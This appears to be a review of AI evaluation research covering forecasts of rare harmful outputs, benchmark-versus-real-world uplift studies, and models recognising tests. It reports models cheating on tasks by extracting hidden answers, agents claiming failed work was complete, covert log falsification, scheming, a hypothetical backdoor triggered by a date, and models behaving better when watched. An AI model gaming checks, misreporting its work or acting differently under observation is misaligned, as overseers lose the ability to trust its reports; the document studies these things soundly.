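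Testers can begin with a sample of prompts of the kind they expect in deployment. For each prompt, they estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's reply shows the behaviour they are worried about. They can do this by collecting many replies to the prompt. Another way, which takes less computation, is to choose a specific harmful sentence and calculate how likely the model is to write it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

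Next, Jones and colleagues rank the prompts and keep the ten with the highest probabilities. In a sample of 1,000, the highest probability is roughly what to expect from the worst prompt in 1,000, and the tenth highest is roughly what to expect from the worst in 100. They convert each probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which spreads out very small probabilities. *S* is the share of prompts that score above a given *ψ*. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that among the highest scores log *S* will often follow a straight line, log *S* = *aψ* + *b*. They fit that line to the ten points.

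They then extend the line beyond the data. To forecast the worst prompt among *n*, they set *S* to 1/*n*, which gives *ψ* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, and convert that score back into a probability.

Suppose, for example, that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the line gives the worst prompt in 100 a probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 a probability of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line stays straight on this scale, the exponent will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts. That gives a probability of about 0.2 per cent for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 1.7 per cent for the worst in 100,000. A test that took one reply to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have been clean, but a deployment with 100,000 prompts would probably include one that works about once in 60 tries.

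The same line also gives the chance of at least one harmful reply across a whole deployment. If the prompts have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ of producing one, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). Jones and colleagues found that it can be high even when no single prompt reliably produces a harmful reply, because many small chances add up.

To check the forecasts, they generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and divided them into small tests and large simulated deployments. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 per cent were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. About a third of all the forecasts were too low, which means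 they understated the risk. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72 per cent of the time.

Most of these forecasts concerned a single harmful sentence, but a model can word the same instructions in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment with real replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, counting a reply as harmful if it contained a key word. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would produce a harmful reply more than half the time.

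Collecting enough real replies takes a lot of sampling, but Angell and colleagues have since found a method that needs fewer. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect its replies, and give less weight to those the original model would be unlikely to produce. This matched the results of plain sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the replies. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models seldom have.

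### When the forecast is too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) sets out the two assumptions on which the forecast depends. The line must stay nearly straight from the size of the test to the size of the deployment, and the test must contain the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompts, but a deployment with ten billion will contain about a hundred. The ten highest scores in the test would then come from other kinds of prompt, and a line through them could be far too low.

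Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on toxic messages that real users had sent to a chatbot, and forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. Their worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose for its large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the simulated deployment was only about eight times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues had one model write all the prompts for each substance from one instruction, so the prompts were probably more alike than messages from real users. That may be why their forecasts were more accurate.

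Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself until its worst failures fall along the line used for the forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. They caution that a model trained on a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. They recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

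Forecasts for a real release would also have to extrapolate much further than anyone has checked. Jones and colleagues extrapolated to deployments at most about a thousand times as large as their tests, but a release with 100 million conversations is 100,000 times as large as a test with 1,000 prompts. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold at larger scales, but checking this would require the enormous test that the method is meant to avoid.

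They also assume that deployment prompts come from the same mix as test prompts. They suggest drawing test prompts from past use or a small beta test, which should work reasonably well for ordinary users. Attackers are a harder case because they change their prompts when the old ones stop working. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the more extreme example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Prompts from earlier years would all have elicitation probabilities near zero, so a line through the ten highest would not predict the failure. Hilton thinks researchers are more likely to find such a failure by examining the model's internals than by sampling its replies, but his team's experiments with language models have so far used very small ones, with one to four layers.

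## Do benchmark scores predict what happens outside the test?

Jones and colleagues could check their forecasts by collecting more replies from the same models. But many release decisions depend on events that can't be observed by collecting more replies, such as whether a novice could produce a virus with a model's help. To learn how well a score predicts those events, researchers have to observe them separately and compare them with the score. They have done this for laboratory biology, medical advice and research, and a few accidents have provided evidence about hacking.

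### Biology on a screen and in a laboratory

Some of the most alarming scores have come from biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical troubleshooting questions, even within the experts' own specialities. A developer might reasonably infer that such a model would greatly help a beginner in a laboratory.

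Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that inference in a randomised trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. One group of 77 had access to models and the internet, and the other 76 had access to the internet alone. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in a working laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

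The participants worked on five tasks that together imitate the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no instructions or other guidance, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

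The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with models, 4 did so (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half.

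Other results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 79.7 against 62.5 per cent, and was statistically significant. The group with models also finished cell culture about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people with models than without completed the step. They also pooled all the tasks and estimated that models improved success on a typical one by a factor of 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this pooled analysis only after low completion rates had weakened their planned analyses.

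The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from models. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8 per cent of people would complete the central tasks with the internet and 40.4 per cent with models. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is much better evidence of how hard the work is. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of the people with models, or about 21 people, would succeed, but only 4 did.

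Zhang and colleagues found a far larger effect in work done entirely on a computer. Their 57 novices worked on problems from eight biology benchmarks, spending up to 13 hours on the longest, either with several leading models or with the internet alone. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with models (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Their accuracy was roughly three and a half times as high, at just over 17% compared with about 5% for novices with the internet alone.

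On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 per cent with the internet and 27.7 per cent with models. Experts working without models scored 22.2 per cent, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did. Models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2 per cent alone, while novices with models scored 25.3 per cent. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with models scored 27.8 per cent and the best model alone scored 21.1 per cent, but a few participants had found questions from that exam posted online.

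### Why the two biology studies disagree

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies. The bottom of Zhang and colleagues' interval is about 2.4 when converted to a ratio of success rates, so it barely overlaps with the laboratory study's interval. The age of the models doesn't explain it either, because both studies used mostly the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

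The most obvious difference is that a model can supply the answers to a computer-based test itself, but a person has to do laboratory work by hand. A model can describe how healthy cells look, but the novice has to recognise them and keep them free of contamination. Participants in both arms of the Hong trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe.

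Besides manual work, assembling DNA required a good deal of analysis that a model could in principle have done, but the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as the other group's. An expert might have noticed the models' errors, but a novice often can't. A benchmark with questions written by experts in technical language also doesn't test whether a novice would know what to ask.

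People also varied in how they used the models. In the laboratory, 40 per cent of those with access never uploaded a picture to a model, and heavier users did no better at cell culture than lighter ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their own participants relied on the models too little, since 83 per cent tried to verify the answers and many scored lower than the models did alone.

Time may also have mattered. The laboratory sessions totalled 156 hours, enough for people with only the internet to find much of what they would have got from a model on the first day. A result from Zhang and colleagues fits this explanation. In a long virology task, they gave every participant the key scientific paper at the start, and the advantage of having a model disappeared. Participants with models scored 53.4 per cent, and those without scored 58.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues caution that a missing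 section of the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected that task.

Biology scores for mid-2025 models overstated how much a novice would gain in a laboratory, though they predicted fairly well what a novice could do at a desk. Neither study tested trained biologists or well-resourced groups, who were the focus of Anthropic's concern about Mythos 5. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

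### Hacking puzzles, practice networks and real companies

In hacking, unlike laboratory biology, the test and the target are both software. An agent that can exploit a flaw in a practice program can take the same steps against a real program with the same flaw, without needing an unskilled person to carry them out. A high score should therefore predict real-world ability more directly than in biology. The larger problem in recent testing has been that scores stop rising while models continue to improve.

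Many cyber benchmarks consist of puzzles, each with a planted weakness and a hidden piece of text that proves the solver got in. Strong models have begun to reach the maximum score on such tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced that model, reports that it scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, and acknowledges that the test cannot measure anything higher. A perfect score gives only a lower bound on a model's ability. For example, if a model solved all 40 Cybench tasks, the rule for clean tests would imply a success rate of at least 93 per cent on tasks of the same kind, but not on harder ones.

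Puzzles also test one step at a time, whereas an attack on a company requires many steps in a row, so two models with similarly high puzzle scores may differ greatly in what they can do to a network. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like The Last Ones, and an agent gets one try at each. If it succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time, it will complete the attack 19 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it will complete the attack 72 per cent of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real agents can retry a failed step.

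AISI's practice networks can still distinguish between models that have mastered the puzzles, but not very precisely. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at Cooling Tower, which gives a confidence interval of about 7 to 65 per cent for its success rate.

A practice network that nobody is defending can make an agent look more capable than it would be against a real company. The company may have staff who notice an intruder and shut off access halfway through, so an agent that needs many easily detected attempts could succeed on the practice network and fail against the company. To measure the difference, testers would have to add defenders or attack a real company with its permission.

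Accidents have shown that the skills carry over outside the test. The Hugging Face break-in was one, and in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three earlier incidents in which Claude models had reached the systems of real organisations. These events weren't experiments, and they don't show how often an attack would succeed, but they do show that success on practice systems isn't just an artefact of those systems. In this field, puzzle scores and small token budgets have tended to understate what the best models can do.

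### Software tasks and a measurement that failed

Software benchmark scores can be too high or too low. The SWE-bench score was too high for the maintainers who would have rejected many of the fixes that passed. But automated tests may be a sufficient standard for a user who only needs a script to run once.

METR (2026), an independent evaluator, had a more basic problem measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the model's cheating. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task (in human working hours, as in AISI's estimates for hacking) that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

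| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon (hours) | 95 per cent confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | over 270 | outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement. That conclusion may well have been correct, but METR based it mostly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, rather than on the test it had set out to run. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's account before publication, though METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.

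Which row of the table best predicts behaviour outside the test depends on the deployment. A company that uses an agent to write billing software wants the software to work, so a run that only fools the checks is a failure. An attacker trying to break into a system doesn't care whether the agent uses the intended route. A single time horizon can't show that the same run can fail as honest engineering but succeed at finding weaknesses.

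Scores also leave out whether an agent admits that it has failed, which matters a great deal when people delegate work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review, describes a study of ten models working in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In 641 of 849 failed runs (75.5 per cent), the agent ended by reporting that the work was complete. The benchmark's own checks correctly recorded these runs as failures, but a manager relying only on the final message would have counted them as successes.

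### Research without an answer key

In most tests of AI research, an agent tries to improve a number, such as the speed at which a small model trains. Agents have beaten human experts at several tasks of this kind. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports, however, that in 2024 and 2025 agents did better than experts when both had a short time and worse when both had a long time, so the ranking would have depended on the length of the test.

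Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether AI agents' success at improving a score carries over to research questions that have no score to improve. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use, additional computing power and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

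Kirgis and colleagues had good reasons to have the original researchers judge the agent's work, although blind review by outsiders would have looked more impartial. When NeurIPS reviewed the same papers twice, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected the second time. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and announce only the acceptances. The original researchers had spent months on the same question as the agent, so they were well placed to recognise real progress.

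The agent did all the engineering without human help, but both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. It proposed directions much like those of the original researchers, then rejected them after trying them on small or artificial datasets. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half its model budget unspent.

The agent sent its drafts to AI reviewers for dozens of rounds. They never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats to its findings instead of running the better experiment it needed. Both papers also exceeded the conference's length limit.

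Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that a machine had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own coding software and saw nearly all the same failures, so a single poor scaffold was probably not the cause. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. The study is best read as evidence that, in mid-2026, research engineering scores overstated an agent's ability to carry out a whole research project.

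Benchmark scores can be a better guide to performance outside the test when success looks the same in both settings. In mathematics, a proof is right or wrong whether it answers a benchmark question or an open problem. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. Open-ended AI research also requires deciding which questions are worth pursuing and when an experiment has gone wrong, and benchmark designers usually make those decisions before the agent starts.

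### The evaluation gap and its medical example

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by over 100 experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how a system performs in pre-release tests and how it performs in the real world. It attributes the gap partly to poor construct validity and partly to the variety of uses. For example, it cites a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. Those models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

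Its other example is a medical study, which it describes as finding clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions with models that had performed well on benchmarks. The original study supports a narrower claim. *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (Bhimani, 2025) comes from Hippocratic AI, which sells automated telephone agents to healthcare providers. It describes how 6,234 American nurses and doctors evaluated 307,038 calls with the company's agent, which handles patient education, follow-up and administration but does not diagnose.

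The calls appear to have been tests by clinicians, not conversations with patients. A later paper from the company, *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), counts clinicians' test calls separately from live patient calls. The published summary of the original study gives no benchmark score for the agent, so it isn't evidence that an agent can score well and still give bad advice.

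The study does show how testing in context can improve a product. The share of correct medical advice rose from about 80 per cent in the first version to 99.38 per cent in the fourth, as the company fixed the errors that clinicians found. The share of advice that raised concerns about severe harm rose from 0.06 to 0.10 per cent before falling to 0.00. Severe errors are still possible at that rate. Even if all 307,038 calls had gone to the final version without a severe error, the upper bound would be about 100 such errors in 10 million calls, and Mukherjee and colleagues report that the system has now handled more than 10 million calls from patients.

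Their paper also shows how much the surrounding system can change the result. In the company's evaluation of real conversations, its main model made medication errors 3.1 per cent of the time when working alone, but only 0.01 per cent of the time in the full system, where more than thirty other models supervise it. Testing the main model alone would therefore have greatly overstated the product's danger. Mukherjee and colleagues add that many apparent reasoning errors begin with a misheard word, which a written benchmark cannot detect. All these figures come from the company's assessment of its own product, so an independent audit would be useful.

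### A direct test with members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, provide much stronger evidence of a gap between test scores and performance in use. They gave 1,298 adults in Britain descriptions of medical situations, such as a student's sudden, severe headache, and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

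When Bean and colleagues gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent. The control group, who worked without the models, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that model users had. The two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do next, and most people chose wrongly.

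The models' responses included a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, often because people had left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the person's first message was incomplete. Even when the responses included a relevant condition, many people left it out of their final answer, perhaps because they received more than two suggestions on average and only about a third were correct. In one extreme case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

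Bean and colleagues also checked whether a benchmark could have predicted these results. They collected medical exam questions on the same topics as the scenarios and compared each model's exam score with its users' scores. The exam score was higher in 26 of 30 comparisons and largely uncorrelated with the users' scores. They then used another language model to simulate the users, but the simulated users' scores were also too high and only weakly related to the real users' scores.

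The models in the study are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions when a user leaves something out. The participants were also imagining an illness, so they may have taken less care than someone in pain. But Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in biology, where models did better alone than with the novices they were assisting. For medical advice, the exam scores overstated the benefit to the public. For a dangerous capability, the same difficulty would make an attacker who uses the model clumsily less of a threat than you would expect from the model's score. That reassurance would not extend to an agent that works without a human in between.

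### Whether scores put models in the right order

Benchmark scores can overstate or understate a danger and still rank models correctly, which may be enough if testers only want to know which model to examine first. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, compared the rankings from twelve benchmarks, which ranged from science questions to simulated paid professional work. The comparison covered the 96 model versions that had scores on all twelve on a public leaderboard in July 2026. Every pair of benchmarks ranked the models similarly, with an average correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order.

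Newer models tend to do better at everything, which accounts for some of the agreement between scores. Release date alone explained about half of the variation in the general ability that the benchmarks had in common. The four benchmarks of professional work did not form a distinct group, so a developer that adds one to its screen may learn less from it than the name suggests.

Zhu compared benchmarks only with other benchmarks, so their agreement can't show that any of them predicts results at work. A correlation across weak and strong models is also little evidence that benchmarks rank the few strongest models correctly, and most decisions about new releases concern those models. Screening can probably distinguish a 2024 model from a 2026 model, but it may not show which of two leading models is more dangerous.

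Bean and colleagues' figures show that similar models can rank differently once people are involved. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model named a relevant condition.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, with the full scenario | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| In conversation with a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |

Command R+ scored lowest when it worked alone but highest in conversation. The conversation scores had margins of error of about six points either way, so its lead may be due to chance. But someone who chose Llama 3 for its near-perfect score working alone would have had no evidence that it served users better than the other two.

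## Do models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested?

In Bean and colleagues' medical study, the gap between test scores and performance in use came largely from what people left out or overlooked. A model can also cause a gap by behaving differently in tests than in ordinary use. Tests often contain signs that could let a model tell it is being tested, such as a multiple-choice format, an invented company or a suspiciously convenient chance to break the rules.

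Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The term does not imply that the model is conscious. Some studies measure whether a model can recognise a test, some whether it says so, and some whether it acts differently as a result. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it and behave no differently. Test results become misleading only if the model's behaviour changes. That change is the hardest of the three to measure, because the tester has to find out what the model does when there is no test.

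### Recognising a test

Most work on whether models recognize tests builds on *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect judgment scores 1. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that scores in that study reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents.

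Li and colleagues then ran their own version with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. They also found that judges from all three companies tended to rate real conversations with Claude models as more natural than those with other models. This is a flaw in the usual method, because a model's score depends partly on which models' conversations are used to represent real use.

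These figures measure how well models can spot a test when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. That assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

A more realistic test is harder for models to recognise, but they can still recognise it in some tasks. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a simulated version of Claude Code and ran ordinary tasks in it, taken from their own staff's use of the real tool. When shown a simulated run beside a real one, most models did worse than chance at identifying the simulation, and the best was right 62 per cent of the time. But when the simulated tasks offered a chance to sabotage AI safety research, the models could again tell which run was the test.

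Better simulation can remove clues in the environment, such as fake-looking files, but an unusual task can itself suggest a test. Souly and colleagues point out that this isn't a problem if the same task also comes up in deployment, since the task would look just as suspicious there. But many of the worst risks involve tasks that models rarely or never do in deployment.

### Saying so

Developers usually look for evaluation awareness by having another model search the tested model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test". Souly and colleagues found such remarks in 36.3 per cent of their scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 17.1 per cent with a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, when the models reasoned before acting. Although the Opus model made these remarks less often, it was slightly better than the Sonnet model at recognising the sabotage tests when asked directly.

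The gap between the two measures widened sharply with the next model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK AISI found Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. Unprompted mentions fell from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 per cent for Opus 4.6. A developer who only counted mentions would have concluded that evaluation awareness had fallen by about four-fifths, even though the ability to recognise tests had more than tripled.

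Researchers have therefore looked inside the models for signs that they recognize a test. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes training one copy of a model to turn an activation into a written explanation, and another copy to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the more information about the original the explanation must contain.

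With this method, Anthropic found signs of recognition on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified and in 16 per cent of runs on a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, compared with under 1 per cent of real conversations on Claude.ai. Claude never mentioned being tested in the destructive-action test.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing test awareness if the explanation at any of those points referred to a test. Sampling more points would probably have raised the percentages, so the contrast between tests and real conversations is more informative than the exact percentages.

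Nobody can check these explanations against what a model "believes", and they sometimes include details that are not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked them indirectly. When they made a test more realistic, the method detected less recognition that it was a test, as it should if the method works. The method also flagged two of 50 real coding sessions from Anthropic staff, and both were about designing evaluations.

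Other ways of reading activations have done less well. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, while keeping any mention of the test out of its reasoning. They tried three families of detection methods on its activations, not including Anthropic's method, and none reliably predicted when the sign would appear. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that activations in six open models distinguished tests from real prompts, but the strength of this signal was barely related to whether the model mentioned a test.

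### Acting differently

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran the best-known experiments on behaviour. They put models in invented situations where they could act covertly. In one, an agent recorded readings above a permitted limit and could falsify the log to avoid a penalty. The researchers then altered the models' written reasoning. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results: covert behaviour became more common when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being tested, and less common when they introduced it. Since the researchers changed only the reasoning and not the situation, this is direct evidence that recognising the test caused some of the good behaviour.

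The same project trained models to avoid covert behaviour. The training made this behaviour rarer, but it also made the models more likely to recognise tests. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when models see no sign that they are being tested.

OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026) traces how this reasoning developed in its model o3. The share of alignment-test runs in which o3 wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during a stage of training aimed only at capability, with no alignment training. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

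More reasoning about oversight did not always bring better behaviour. In one scenario, o3 filled in a private survey that would decide what powers it received, then had to give a safety board a copy of its answers. During training it reasoned more and more about who might be checking, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. OpenAI notes that a model can correctly identify an alignment test and still guess wrongly which behaviour will score well.

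Other experiments have changed models' behaviour by changing the signs of a test. *Value Leakage* (2026), which measured how far models' own values bias their answers, added a sentence to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation. The bias fell sharply in almost every model tried. The sentence may also have hinted that the model should be careful, so the result doesn't show what a model would do after recognising a test unaided. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers damped internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

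However, experiments that alter a model's internals are hard to interpret. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) found that in one open model, the parts involved in mentioning a test were also partly involved in refusing requests. Damping these parts can therefore make a model refuse less often even if recognizing a test has no effect on whether it refuses. The researchers attributed about half of the fall in refusals to this overlap, and at most a tenth to the model no longer mentioning the test in its output.

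A model's remarks about being tested may have little effect on its behavior. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models trained to write code in a slightly different style during tests. They removed every detectable mention of a test from the models' reasoning, and the difference in style between tests and other use remained, at 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another.

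### When recognition makes little difference

Several studies have found small effects or none. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research on 25 models in which only five had compliance rates that differed by more than 1 per cent between the two settings. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed remarks about being tested in the reasoning of open models and found that the answers changed at most slightly. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), wording that suggested a test made answers from the open model GPT-OSS-20B more than 1,000 characters longer but hardly changed their accuracy. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports only a weak link in open models between detecting a test and behaving differently, though it examined behaviour in depth in just one model.

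An average effect near zero can also hide large effects in opposite directions. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separated two kinds of remark in the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open model, as it responded to risky requests. When the model reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. A study that counted both as "recognised a test" could find an average effect near zero on compliance.

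Some models behave differently in some tests when they recognise that they are being tested, and the direction of the change depends on the purpose the model infers for the test. The best evidence of a large effect comes from tests that give a capable model an opportunity to misbehave. Many of the null results come from open models, and some concern accuracy, which a model has little reason to change. From this evidence, a developer can neither assume that a particular score is unaffected nor correct it by a standard amount.

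### The evaluation differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the change in behaviour directly. They define the evaluation differential (ED) of a behaviour as its rate in test-like contexts, *T*, minus its rate in deployment-like contexts, *D*:

ED = *T* − *D*

The tasks and the scoring rule have to be the same in both contexts, or the difference might come from harder tasks or a stricter judge. Each behaviour has its own differential, so a model might refuse requests equally often in both contexts but cheat more in one. The definition covers any change in behaviour, whatever its cause. UK AISI found that rewording messages as questions changed a measure of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) by 24 points, with no suggestion that the model had recognised a test.

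In a hypothetical example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5 per cent of test runs, well below the developer's deployment limit of 10 per cent. Other evidence puts the differential at minus 20 percentage points, because test-like contexts suppress scheming. Rearranging the definition gives *D* = *T* − ED, so the rate in deployment is 5 − (−20) = 25 per cent, two and a half times the limit. At this test rate, any differential below minus 5 points would put the deployment rate above the limit.

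They also prove that an average score isn't enough to determine the differential. For example, one model might always show a behaviour in test-like contexts and never in deployment-like ones, while another shows it half the time in both. If half of the runs come from each kind of context, both models average one half, but the first model's differential is 1 − 0 = 1 and the second's is ½ − ½ = 0. More runs would make the averages more precise but would not distinguish the models.

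A model that behaved perfectly in tests and always misbehaved in deployment would also average one half, with a differential of minus 1, so the average doesn't even show the sign of the differential. A benchmark run only in test-like contexts measures *T* but not *D*, so a measured rate of 5 per cent is compatible with any differential from plus 5 to minus 95 points.

### Which claims survive

If a model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested, how much that matters depends on what the developer concludes from the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues sort safety claims by how well they hold up once there is evidence of such a difference.

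| Claim | Example | What remains if behaviour differs in tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this | It can complete a simulated attack on a network | The claim stands, since one genuine success is enough |
| The model does this at most so often | It schemes in no more than 10 per cent of runs | The claim stands if tests bring out the behaviour at least as often as deployment does, but may be false if they suppress it |
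| The model does this at a certain rate | It cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs | The rate holds for the test, and limits the rate in deployment only if the direction of the differential is known |

Gray Swan's reward-hacking rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8 per cent, could overstate or understate how often the model cheats in deployment. It is a cautious upper limit if agents cheat more in tests because they recognise that nothing real is at stake, a possibility that Li and colleagues mention. If agents instead cheat less because they recognise that someone is checking, the true rate is higher, and the benchmark can't measure by how much.

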